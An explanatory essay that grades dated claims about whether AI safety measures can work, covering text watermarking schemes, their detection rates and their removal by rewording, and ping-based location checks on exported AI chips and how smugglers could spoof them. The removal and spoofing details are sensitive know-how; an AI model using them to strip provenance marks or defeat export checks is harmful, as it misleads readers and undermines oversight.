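# How past claims about the feasibility of AI safety measures turned out

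## What a feasibility claim says and how to judge it later

AI safety measures are techniques and rules that developers and governments use to try to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. People have argued, often with great confidence, about whether nearly every one of these measures can work. A feasibility claim is a dated, attributable statement that a measure can or cannot work. For seven measures, such claims are old enough that events up to December 2026 provide evidence about whether they were right: watermarks in AI-written text, checks on the location of AI chips, rules that apply above a set amount of training computation, removal of dangerous knowledge from models, protection of models against theft, audits that look inside a model, and mathematical proof that software is safe.

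The claim "AI text cannot be watermarked" is false if it means that watermarks cannot be built, but close to true if it means that they cannot survive editing by someone determined to remove them.

### Three senses of "feasible"

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every candidate token a probability, and a random number determines which of the likely ones comes next. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with either "overcast" or "grey". A text watermark replaces the random number with one that depends on a secret key and the previous few words. Readers don't notice the change, but someone who has the key can check whether the sequence of words fits the choices the key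 would have produced, and estimate how likely it is that the model was involved.

A measure is technically feasible if engineers can build it and it performs its function under stated conditions. The sentence is wrong in this sense. Google DeepMind described its watermarking method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024. By Anthropic's account, users who unknowingly received watermarked answers gave thumbs up and thumbs down about as often as other users did. OpenAI tested its own method, textGrain, in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector caught about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. OpenAI had set the detector to a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it would wrongly flag 1% of texts without a watermark.

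The sentence does much better on robustness, which is whether the measure still works when someone tries to defeat it. Fan (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, gives OpenAI's figures for 400-token texts after synonym swaps. Detection fell from 92% to 66% when the testers replaced one word in ten, and to 17% when they replaced one in four. There is also an impossibility result, meaning a proof that no method can meet a stated goal under stated assumptions. *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) defines a "strong" watermark as one that an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove without clearly spoiling the text. It proves that, under assumptions it describes as mild, no strong watermark exists, even if the attacker has no access to the key. The same paper allows that weak watermarks remain useful, for instance to keep AI text out of training data or to make cheating on assignments less convenient.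 "Cannot be watermarked" is therefore a fair summary of the theorem only if the speaker means strong watermarks.

Judging adoption means checking whether the people who would have to use a measure do use it. Anthropic's help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, lists the text watermark for models as old as Claude Opus 3, with a warning that it may be unreliable on several older models if a customer changes the sampling settings. OpenAI is switching its watermark on by default only for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the European Union, where the AI Act requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine. Makers have adopted watermarking well ahead of the readers it is meant to inform. OpenAI gives its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, and Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, pointed out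 in late November that most people have no way to test for Claude's watermark either.

A study that the European Commission (2026) published in May makes similar distinctions, grading text-marking techniques separately on effectiveness, robustness, reliability, accessibility and interoperability. Accessibility here means how easily people can check for a mark and interpret the result, which is a major factor in whether readers adopt a technique.

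### Why the word matters in law

Legislators write "feasible" into statutes and seldom say which sense they mean. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would make the Commerce Department require location checks in exported AI chips "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. A June 2026 text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) extends the deadline from 180 days to a year and keeps the phrase. Whoever judges what is feasible on that day would decide how much the law requires, and the wording does not account for a technique that matures six months later.

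The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) has a similar clause. It requires AI companies to offer a visible label that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only as far as that is technically feasible. An analysis for the California Assembly describes the same kind of limit on the hidden mark that companies must add from August 2026. These duties cover images, video and audio; TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that they do not cover text. If regulators believe a confident claim that marking is infeasible, a duty with this limit no longer requires anything, while a confident claim that it is feasible may lead to a duty that no product can meet. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) observed that watermarking had become more popular with policymakers while it was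 still unclear whether existing methods would achieve what they wanted.

Companies use the idea too. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (October 2026) promises transparency "within the limits of today's technology", which leaves the company to define those limits.

### Five things a speaker has to fix

In a 2015 class on forecasting (Edge, 2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described how prominent pundits seem to make bold predictions but omit the conditions, time frame and likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy afterwards. Scoring a feasibility claim requires knowing the measure, the threat model, the tolerable cost or error rate, the date by which the claim should hold, and who is making it, with what interest in the answer.

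A feasibility claim needs to name the measure precisely because one word often covers several techniques. For example, Anthropic marks text with a statistical pattern in the choice of words, and image files with a signed note in their metadata. Evidence that editing can remove the pattern from text doesn't show whether the signed note can be removed from an image file.

A threat model describes the attackers a measure must withstand, including their skill, money and access. A student in a hurry may fail to remove a watermark that a propaganda office could remove by paraphrasing the text with its own language model. Speakers leave out the threat model more easily than anything else on the list, because each has a particular attacker in mind and assumes the listener does too.

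Small differences in error rates can greatly change what a claim means. Suppose that a university checks 1,000 essays, 50 of them written by a chatbot with a watermark, and that the detector finds 95% of those 50. It correctly flags 47 or 48 essays. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags nine or ten of the 950 honest essays, so about one accusation in six is wrong. At 0.1%, the rate at which Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reported 91–95% detection in December 2026, about one accusation in fifty is wrong. If the students who cheated swap a quarter of their words and detection drops to the 17% in OpenAI's test, a detector with a 1% false positive rate flags eight or nine guilty students and nine or ten innocent ones. "Watermarks catch 95% of AI text" could describe either of the first two situations, although the first produces ten times as many false accusations.

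A feasibility claim needs a deadline so that it can later be judged either right or wrong. If someone says that a measure can work but gives no date, no failure can refute the claim, because success may still come next year. A single success would refute the claim that a measure will never work, but no number of failures can finally confirm it. With a deadline, either claim can be judged once the date passes. A stated probability would allow a finer score, but a flat "can" or "cannot" is enough for a verdict.

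Speakers on both sides of a dispute may have an interest in its outcome. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips in question, has campaigned against location checks with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds that the bill forbids all three, but the Action Fund is campaigning for the bill. An interest is a reason to look for a test that somebody else ran, though it does not make the speaker wrong. The same caution applies when OpenAI reports, without figures, that textGrain matched or beat the rival methods OpenAI tried.

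### Rewriting a vague claim

Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, put a whole feasibility claim into the title of a blog post on 2 July 2026. It has a date of publication and an author. But "text AI watermarks" takes in every method that anyone might invent, "trivial" has no unit, and "always" has no end. A version that somebody could score might run:

> At any time up to 31 December 2027, people with no programming skill and no access to the key can edit 400-token passages that carry OpenAI's text watermark so that the detector catches fewer than 20% of them at a 1% false positive rate. They use free tools and spend at most five minutes on each passage, and readers in a blind comparison rate the edited passages no worse than the originals.

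Beside it would stand the speaker's name, employer and any stake in watermarks or in rival detection software.

OpenAI's own figures show that swapping one word in four brings detection down to 17%, which is under the threshold. They don't show how long an ordinary person takes to do it, or whether the result still reads well, so the rewritten claim remains open until someone runs the test with people. If the rewriter had defined "trivial" as changing one word in ten, the same figures would count against the claim, since the detector still found 66% of such passages. The choice of definition can therefore decide the verdict, and anyone who rewrites an old claim after the results are in can pick the definition that gives the verdict they want. It is safest to use the most natural reading of the speaker's words at the time, and to say so where two readings would lead to different verdicts.

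### Verdicts, and which claims count

Four verdicts are enough to describe how these claims turned out. Suppose an engineer said in March 2024 that by the end of 2026 a filter would stop 95% of requests to a chatbot for phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) while refusing no more than 1% of ordinary requests. The claim assumes that users can only type into the chat window.

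| Verdict | Condition | Invented outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Borne out | Events match the claim on every stated condition | An outside test in October 2026 finds that the filter stops 97% and refuses 0.6% of ordinary requests |
| Borne out in a weaker form | The core came true, but a stated condition had to give way | The filter stops 96% but refuses 4% of ordinary requests |
| Overturned | Events contradict the core of the claim | Half of all attempts succeed if the user asks for the email as a poem |
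| Undecided | The date lies ahead, or no adequate evidence exists | The company runs the filter and has published no figures |

"Borne out in a weaker form" could easily cover any claim, so it applies only when the condition that failed was not the claim's main point. If a speaker promised that a measure would withstand attack, and it works only when nobody attacks it, the claim is overturned.

The same scale applies to doubters, but the verdict on a doubter is not always the opposite of the verdict on the believer. In the table's second row, the believer was half right. A doubter who said in March 2024 that no filter would reach both numbers by the end of 2026 was right in that case, but one who said that phishing requests "cannot be filtered" was wrong.

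A claim belongs in the record if it is dated, attributable and specific enough to be proved wrong. For each measure, the record needs claims from both believers and doubters, because failed predictions from one side would show only that such predictions can be found. The requirement that claims be specific excludes much careful writing. Reuel and colleagues state that they make no claims about the feasibility of the tools they list, so there is nothing to score. OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations, which is dated and attributable, but it is hard to think of an event that would prove it wrong. The remaining claims come disproportionately from people who were willing to be definite, and they may not be typical of expert opinion.

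### Weights, training compute and fine-tuning

Most of the seven measures act on a model's weights or on the process that produces them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. The weights are numbers that represent the strengths of the connections between units. They are set during training, when the model processes billions or trillions of examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training, which is why thieves would want them.

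Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as one multiplication. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s means operations per second and measures a chip's speed. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A chip that performed a thousand trillion operations per second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and 32,000 such chips running without a pause would need about five weeks.

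Fine-tuning is further training on additional data after a model's initial training. It changes the same weights but costs much less. A developer can fine-tune a model on X-ray images to make it better at radiology, or on examples of refusals so that it turns down dangerous requests. Someone else with access to the weights can fine-tune it again to undo the refusals.

With an open-weight model, everyone has that access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) uses the term for models whose weights the public can download and freely modify and fine-tune. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of research needs, estimates that the best of them trail the leading closed models by only several months. It also advises that a worst-case assessment of such a model has to consider what the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. The threat model for a safeguard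 inside an open-weight model therefore includes an attacker who holds the weights, can retrain them in private, and can try as often as their budget allows.

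## Watermarking text written by AI

A text watermark sits in the software that picks each token, not in the model's weights. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes working out how to make that choice carry a signal, shortly after he began a leave at OpenAI in 2022 and before ChatGPT came out. Google and Anthropic now use closely related schemes. The arithmetic of Aaronson's scheme is simple enough to do by hand, and it explains much of how claims about text watermarks later turned out.

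### How the scheme works

In the earlier cold-weather example, suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability p of 0.8 and "grey" a probability of 0.2. Aaronson's scheme feeds the secret key and the previous few tokens into a pseudorandom function, a formula whose output looks random to anyone without the key but can be reproduced by anyone who has it. The function gives each candidate token its own number r between 0 and 1. The software then computes each candidate's r^(1/p) and picks the token with the largest result.

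If "overcast" has an r of 0.5 and "grey" has 0.8, the results are 0.5^1.25 = 0.42 and 0.8^5 = 0.33, so "overcast" is chosen despite its lower r. If "grey" had an r of 0.9, its result would be 0.59 and it would be chosen instead. The exponent lowers the results of unlikely tokens just enough that, across all keys, a token with probability p is chosen a fraction p of the time. Taking logarithms shows why. The quantity −ln(r)/p follows an exponential distribution with rate p, and the token with the largest r^(1/p) has the smallest value of this quantity. The chance that one exponential variable is the smallest of several equals its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Here the rates are probabilities that add up to 1, so that chance is p. This is the basis for Aaronson's statement that the watermark does not reduce quality.

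The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model or the prompt. It recomputes r for every token in the text and adds up ln(1/(1−r)). An r of 0.5 adds only 0.69 to the sum, while an r of 0.99 adds 4.6. In text unrelated to the key, r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so each token adds 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A 200-token passage of such text therefore scores about 200, with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14.

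Suppose that every token in a marked passage was a free choice between two equally likely options. The software always took the one with the higher r, and the higher of two random numbers adds 1.5 on average, so the passage scores about 300. If only one token in five was a free choice and the rest were certain, 40 tokens add 1.5 each and 160 add 1 each, for a total of 220. The detection threshold for a 1% false positive rate is about 234.

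| 200-token passage | Average score | Standard deviation | Share above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 200 | 14 | 1% |
| Marked, every token a choice between two equal options | 300 | 16 | over 99.9% |
| Marked, one token in five a choice between two equal options | 220 | 14 | about 16% |

Longer passages are easier to detect, because the extra score grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. At 1,000 tokens, the detector would catch about 78% of passages with one free token in five. But extra length doesn't help where the model has no choice of token. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence naming Isaac Newton's most famous work, in which only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia". Code and arithmetic contain many such places, and Rijo reports that OpenAI found "substantially lower" detection rates for mathematics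 than for psychology.

Editing does so much damage because each r depends on the previous few tokens as well as on the token itself, so changing one token spoils its own score and the next few. In a scheme that looks back four tokens, replacing one token in ten at random leaves 0.9^5, or 59%, of the scores intact. Replacing one in four leaves 24%, so the detector loses about three-quarters of its evidence even though three-quarters of the text is unchanged. A designer can make the watermark sturdier by shortening the look-back, but the same short contexts then recur more often, which gives an outsider more material for working out the pattern.

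### Google's tournament and OpenAI's budget

SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method that Anthropic adapted for Claude, replaces the formula r^(1/p) with a knockout tournament. In a small version, the software draws eight candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. A keyed function gives each token a 0 or a 1, and the token with the higher value in each pair advances, with ties settled at random. The second and third rounds use fresh values, and the final winner becomes the next token. The detector checks whether the tokens in a text have unusually high values on average. If the model is certain of the next token, all eight candidates are the same and the tournament changes nothing, so SynthID-Text, like Aaronson's scheme, depends on the model having more than one plausible next token. The published system uses about 30 rounds and calculates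 the outcome directly, because drawing the candidates would require about a billion of them.

In Aaronson's scheme, the key and the preceding text determine the next token, so a user who repeats a question can get the same answer. This is a drawback for a company selling a chatbot, and OpenAI designed textGrain, its 2026 method, to avoid it. Li Xiang, the first author of OpenAI's technical report, gave Fan the example of a model equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the two words remain equally likely, and under any one key the choice is still partly random. OpenAI sets an "entropy budget" that limits how much of the randomness the key can remove.

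This variety makes the mark harder to detect. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, calculate how much of a marked text must survive editing for any detector to find the mark. Suppose the text has n tokens, a share n^(−a) of it survives, and the model's most likely token typically has a probability of 1 − n^(−b). Aaronson's scheme stays detectable as long as 2a + b is below 1, while the basic version of textGrain needs 2a + 2b to be below 1. In a 10,000-token text where the most likely token typically has a probability of 90%, roughly 3% of the text must survive for Aaronson's scheme and 10% for textGrain. The theorems describe very long texts, so these percentages only indicate the size of the gap.

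Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also show that a different design could have avoided part of this loss. They construct a toy scheme that preserves just as much randomness and remains detectable in a case where textGrain's watermark is not. They also propose a better detector, because OpenAI's, which adds up logarithms much as Aaronson's does, falls short of the best possible one in some settings. OpenAI's detection figures from October 2026 therefore measure only one design with one detector, and other designs may do better against light editing.

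### What people claimed

Aaronson's early claims about the scheme were modest. In a November 2022 lecture, he said that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal with OpenAI's prototype, and that using another AI to paraphrase the text would defeat the watermark. His later account, from the end of 2025, adds that a person with the key could attribute a document to ChatGPT "with >99.9% confidence". That figure applies to a single positive result. The score of 300 in the example is seven standard deviations above the average for unmarked text, so 99.9% is, if anything, too low there. But a detector whose positive results are that reliable can still miss most marked passages, as it does when only one token in five is free.

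In March 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues at the University of Maryland published *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* and concluded that in practice it could not. Part of their case was a proof that limits the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. This chance is 50% for a coin toss and 100% for a perfect detector. It cannot exceed 1/2 + D − D²/2, where D measures how far apart the two kinds of text are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). When D is 0.2, no detector can exceed 68%. They argued that if language models keep getting better at imitating people, D will shrink and detection will fail.

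The formula is right, but the conclusion depends on D staying small. Chakraborty and colleagues replied within weeks that D grows towards 1 as a detector is given longer texts or more of them, unless human and AI writing are exactly alike. A watermark is also designed to increase D, since marked text looks very unusual to someone with the key, though ordinary to everyone else. Sadasivan and colleagues separately argued against watermarks on the grounds that a good paraphrasing tool pulls marked text back towards ordinary text. In their experiments, repeated paraphrasing made the detectors of the day less effective, and this argument has held up better than the forecast about imitation.

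*Watermarks in the Sand*, by Zhang and colleagues, followed in November 2023 with the impossibility result for strong watermarks. Its two main assumptions are that the attacker can tell whether a changed text is still a good answer to the prompt, and can make small random changes that often keep the answer good and, if repeated enough, could turn it into almost any other good answer. An attacker who keeps making such changes ends up with something close to a random pick from all the good answers. A watermark detector with a low false positive rate must leave nearly all of those answers unflagged, because most good answers to a question never came from the marked model.

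The attack may take a lot of work, which the proof does not rule out. It may need a great many changes, each of which a person or program has to check, and the attacker may have no reliable way to judge the quality of a long contract or technical specification. The attack becomes more worrying as language models improve, though, because they get better at judging and editing text.

OpenAI had a working text watermark in 2024 and did not release it. In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI called the method "highly accurate" and effective even against local tampering such as paraphrasing, but said it was weaker against changes to the whole text, for instance by a translation system or a second AI model, which made it "trivial to circumvention by bad actors". OpenAI also worried that watermarking could stigmatize non-native speakers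 who use AI as a writing aid. The Wall Street Journal reported the same month, from internal documents, that the method was 99.9% effective once ChatGPT had written enough new text, and that nearly 30% of users in a company survey said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark. Aaronson also recalls that people inside the company feared customers would leave for a rival without a watermark.

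Brookings, a Washington think tank, took a middle position in its early 2024 guide to AI fingerprints. It considered it realistic to make evasion harder, so that readers could identify most AI-generated content, mainly from popular models. It expected watermarks to be of limited use where the stakes are high.

Goedecke claims in the title of a July 2026 piece that text watermarks will always be trivial to remove, and gives three reasons. First, anyone with access to even a fairly weak model that doesn't watermark its output can use it to reword the text. Second, the EU's rules would lead to a free public detector, so people could keep adjusting a text until the detector no longer flagged it. Third, the EU wants marking methods to be interoperable, which would push companies to publish techniques that Goedecke believes depend on secrecy.

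### From an unreleased tool to a legal duty

Google was the first large provider to watermark its chatbot's text, using SynthID-Text in Gemini. The others followed because Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, with methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible" (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2026). The article began to apply on 2 August 2026. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) explains that a later regulation gave systems already on the EU market by that date until 2 December to comply, and that these included most of the chatbots people used that summer. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025).

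Academic experts worked with over 100 stakeholders to write a Code of Practice that turns Article 50(2) into specific commitments, and finished it on 10 June 2026. Verfassungsblog expected the European Commission to approve the Code, after which regulators would presume that providers who follow it comply with the article. By Anthropic's count, about 190 organisations had signed by mid-August. The Code partly allows for the difficulty of detecting watermarks in short texts, since its glossary exempts texts of under 200 tokens from the marking duty, according to the United Nations University (UNU).

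Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region. OpenAI announced on 5 October 2026 that it would make its watermark the default only in the EU, with the rollout taking place over the following weeks. It also let business customers anywhere turn the watermark on for text they generate through its API. Gábor (2026), in *Életbe lépett az új uniós szabályozás, vége az AI-jal való trükközéseknek*, reported on 2 December that the EU rule had taken effect. Whether OpenAI had finished its EU rollout by then is unconfirmed.

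OpenAI's detection rates for unedited text, about 80% at 200 tokens and 95% at 400, fit Aaronson's 2022 figure of a "few hundred tokens" well. If every passage had allowed the same freedom in choosing words, doubling the length should have raised the rate from 80% to about 98%. The lower measured rate suggests that some passages allow much less freedom than others on the same subject, which makes the watermark harder to detect.

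OpenAI said in 2024 that its earlier method withstood local tampering. textGrain's drop to 17% when synonyms replace a quarter of the words casts some doubt on that statement, because swapping synonyms is a very local form of tampering. The statement may still be true, since the two methods differ and OpenAI has not published a comparable test of the earlier one. But if the earlier method was among the rivals that textGrain matched or beat in OpenAI's tests, it was probably not much more resistant to tampering.

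Some users feared that a watermark would make the writing worse. Besides the user ratings from Gemini, Anthropic cites a controlled study in which people compared marked and unmarked answers side by side and saw no difference in quality. Fan reports that OpenAI's Astra model showed no meaningful loss on benchmarks with the watermark on, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, noted in August that experts rejected the claim that watermarks degrade AI writing. A month later, however, Hale (2026), in *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable*, described research in which watermarking changed how a model behaved and could make it less secure. Both findings can be true, because raters who compare the quality of ordinary answers would not notice an occasional change in which requests a model refuses.

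### Who can check, and what a positive result means

Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and to businesses that must check their own output. OpenAI decides on access case by case. On the day the December deadline passed, Byrne (2026) quoted Aaronson in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* as "gratified" that the law had passed and "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools.

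The companies have another reason to restrict access to their detectors, besides caution about false accusations. Li, a designer of the watermark, told Fan that an attacker with unlimited access could keep rewording and resubmitting a text until the mark no longer registered. Goedecke's second argument is the same. Restricting access makes the mark harder to remove, but it also leaves most readers unable to benefit from it. Limiting how often each person can query the detector would be a compromise, and Li expects that any wider access would need such limits.

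Separate keys also make watermarks harder to check. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines 100 companies that run the same open-weight model and each mark its output with their own key. A reader would have to query 100 detectors to check a suspicious post. And because the software that picks the tokens adds the watermark, someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave it out. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a text wasn't written by AI.

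A positive result can also mislead, because the detector measures whether the model chose the words, not whether it had the ideas. If someone writes an essay in Hungarian and has Claude translate it, Anthropic confirms that the English version carries a watermark, because Claude chose every word. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objected that the mark also flags text Claude only proofread, which the Act exempts. Anthropic says a light proofread leaves so few of Claude's own words that the mark may not be detected. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, concluded that marks of this type cover both too much and too little even when nobody is trying to cheat. A university that treats a detection as proof of cheating could therefore accuse an honest student even when the detection is accurate, and the students most at risk are the non-native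 speakers OpenAI worried about in 2024.

### Images, and detectors that need no watermark

Image marks have come further than text marks, partly because pictures contain a lot of fine variation that the eye cannot see. Providers combine two techniques. C2PA, an open standard that camera makers also use, adds a cryptographically signed note about a file's origin to its metadata. OpenAI said in 2024 that people can remove this note but cannot easily fake it. A screenshot or format conversion is enough to lose it. SynthID for images, which shares a name with Google's text method, hides a signal in the pixels that may survive some edits. OpenAI says ChatGPT images carry both so that the hidden signal can still identify a file after its metadata is gone. The public can check images and audio with OpenAI's web tool, and can check the signed notes in Claude's files with a free tool from Anthropic.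 The 2023 impossibility proof also covers image generators, so these techniques should not be expected to stop a determined forger.

Other detectors look for patterns typical of AI prose and need no key. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that recognised 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. Among the 1,000 essays of the earlier example, it would have caught 13 of the 50 cheats and accused about 85 honest students. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy, and many people concluded that such detectors could not work. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on texts of many genres and lengths. The best, Pangram, had false positive and false negative rates near zero. It stayed accurate on passages of under 50 words, which are far too short for a watermark, and on text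 from "humanizer" tools that rewrite AI prose to avoid detection. Watermarks still have one advantage, which is that their false positive rate follows from the mathematics of the key. Pangram's was measured on particular models and writers, and could change when the models or writers do.

### How the claims scored

Several of these claims were right about one thing and wrong about another, so each gets separate verdicts for function, robustness and adoption. A dash means the speaker made no claim of that kind.

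| Claim | Function | Robustness | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, 2022: a few hundred tokens are enough, and an AI paraphrase defeats the mark | Borne out | Borne out | – |
| Sadasivan and colleagues, 2023: AI text cannot be reliably detected in practice | Overturned | Borne out for watermarks | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023: no strong watermark is possible | – | Borne out | – |
| Brookings, 2024: marks can make most AI content identifiable, but are of limited use when stakes are high | Borne out | Borne out | Undecided |
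| OpenAI, 2024: the unreleased method is highly accurate, and bad actors can defeat it trivially | Undecided | Borne out | – |
| Goedecke, 2026: text watermarks will always be trivial to remove | – | Undecided | – |

The verdict on Sadasivan and colleagues is the most debatable. Their claim fairly described the detectors of early 2023, and OpenAI's withdrawal of its classifier supports it. Most readers took it as a claim about what would ever be possible, and Pangram's 2025 results contradict that broader claim. The formula is still correct, but language models' writing did not become as hard to distinguish from people's as the argument assumed. A future model's writing might, which would make the conclusion true.

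OpenAI's accuracy claim remains undecided because nobody outside the company could test the method. The 99.9% figure is undecided for the same reason, and also because the newspaper's phrase "enough new text" doesn't specify a length. If 99.9% meant the share of marked passages caught, textGrain falls well short of it at 400 tokens. If it meant confidence in a positive result, almost any watermark can reach it with a strict enough threshold.

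OpenAI's "trivial" is borne out and Goedecke's is not, because OpenAI's claim was narrower. It described what OpenAI's own tests showed about one method in 2024, and both OpenAI and Anthropic still concede that a thorough rewrite or a translation can erase their marks. Goedecke's "always" covers methods that do not exist yet. Aaronson and others want to mark the ideas in a text instead of its words, so that the signal would survive translation, though Aaronson doesn't know whether this is possible. One of Goedecke's three reasons has also failed so far, since no free public detector for these text marks had appeared by early December 2026. The main reason, that another model can reword the text, doesn't depend on a detector and has held up.

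Brookings's claim about adoption is hard to judge because the providers of the most popular chatbots have adopted watermarks, but the public still has no way to read them. The fear that customers would leave a chatbot that watermarks its text is equally hard to judge. OpenAI had this fear when it could have been the only company with a watermark, but the EU's rule now binds its main competitors as well.

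Article 50(2) contains a claim that marks can be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. By December 2026, they were fairly effective on long, unedited prose but not robust to rewriting, and each company's text detector recognised only that company's mark. The article requires these qualities only "as far as this is technically feasible", so no test result could show that the lawmakers were wrong.

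## Checking where AI chips are

The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have kept supplying them. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, traced purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and the ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. Location verification would let a regulator or chip maker confirm that an exported chip is still where its buyer is supposed to keep it. The leading proposal for doing this relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light.

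### How a ping limits a chip's distance

In ping-based location verification, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the landmark sent its message, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must lie within the maximum distance from each.

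Whoever controls the chip can make it look further away than it is by delaying its replies, but they can't make it look closer. Each message contains a fresh random number that the chip must include in its reply, so it can't reply before the message arrives. Congested networks, winding cables and the chip's computing time also add delay, so the landmark can ping the chip many times and use the fastest reply.

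Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Suppose the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km away, so a signal's round trip by fibre would take at least 19 milliseconds. A smuggler could cut this to about 13 milliseconds with a perfectly straight radio link, which would carry the signal at the full speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. A chip that answers in 10 milliseconds is therefore not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland.

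The same test is much harder in northern Vietnam. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there can rule out China only if the reply arrives within about 1.4 milliseconds, and network equipment could easily add that much delay. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts the method's accuracy at about 50 miles. A signal takes 0.8 milliseconds to travel 50 miles and back through fibre, so the method can be that accurate only where a landmark is close to the chip and almost nothing adds delay. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gave a more cautious estimate in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), saying he expected the method to show roughly which country a chip is in.

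GPS is more precise but less suitable. Its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, and a smuggler can fake them.

### What else the check needs

A quick reply is evidence of a chip's location only if that chip sent it. Otherwise, a smuggler could send the chips to Shenzhen, China, and leave a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer for them. To prevent this, each chip must sign every reply with its own secret key, stored where the chip's owner can't read it. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that advanced chips already have a suitable feature, remote attestation, which lets hardware prove its identity to a distant computer.

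If the computer in Kuala Lumpur forwards each message to Shenzhen for a signature, the extra distance of about 2,500 km each way adds at least 25 milliseconds, and the landmark detects the delay. But if someone extracts the key from the chip and copies it to the computer in Kuala Lumpur, that computer passes every test. Because no signal travels faster than light, the response time sets a maximum distance to the key, but this locates the chip only if the key is still inside it.

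The check also needs landmarks near the places where buyers keep their chips, and a record of where each chip is supposed to be. This record is hard to maintain because chips change owners. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends making one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however many times the chip is resold. That body could be the chip designer, a trusted third party, or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls.

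Finally, a regulator has to treat a chip's failure to respond as a reason to investigate, because smugglers can keep their chips off the internet. But some legitimate data centres also keep their machines offline for security, so CSET would combine pings with physical inspections to follow up leads.

### Claims that it would work

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concluded that software checks based on signal delay seemed "both feasible and relatively cheap" to implement in the near future. It estimated that a system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

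Members of Congress took up the claim in May 2025. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who designed computer chips as a physicist, told Reuters that the technology to track chips was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said that "the technology to do it already exists". Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with Foster. Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations said the company already tracked the AI chips in its own data centres. Google's experience shows that tracking is possible when the owner of the chips wants it to work, but smugglers would not want it to work.

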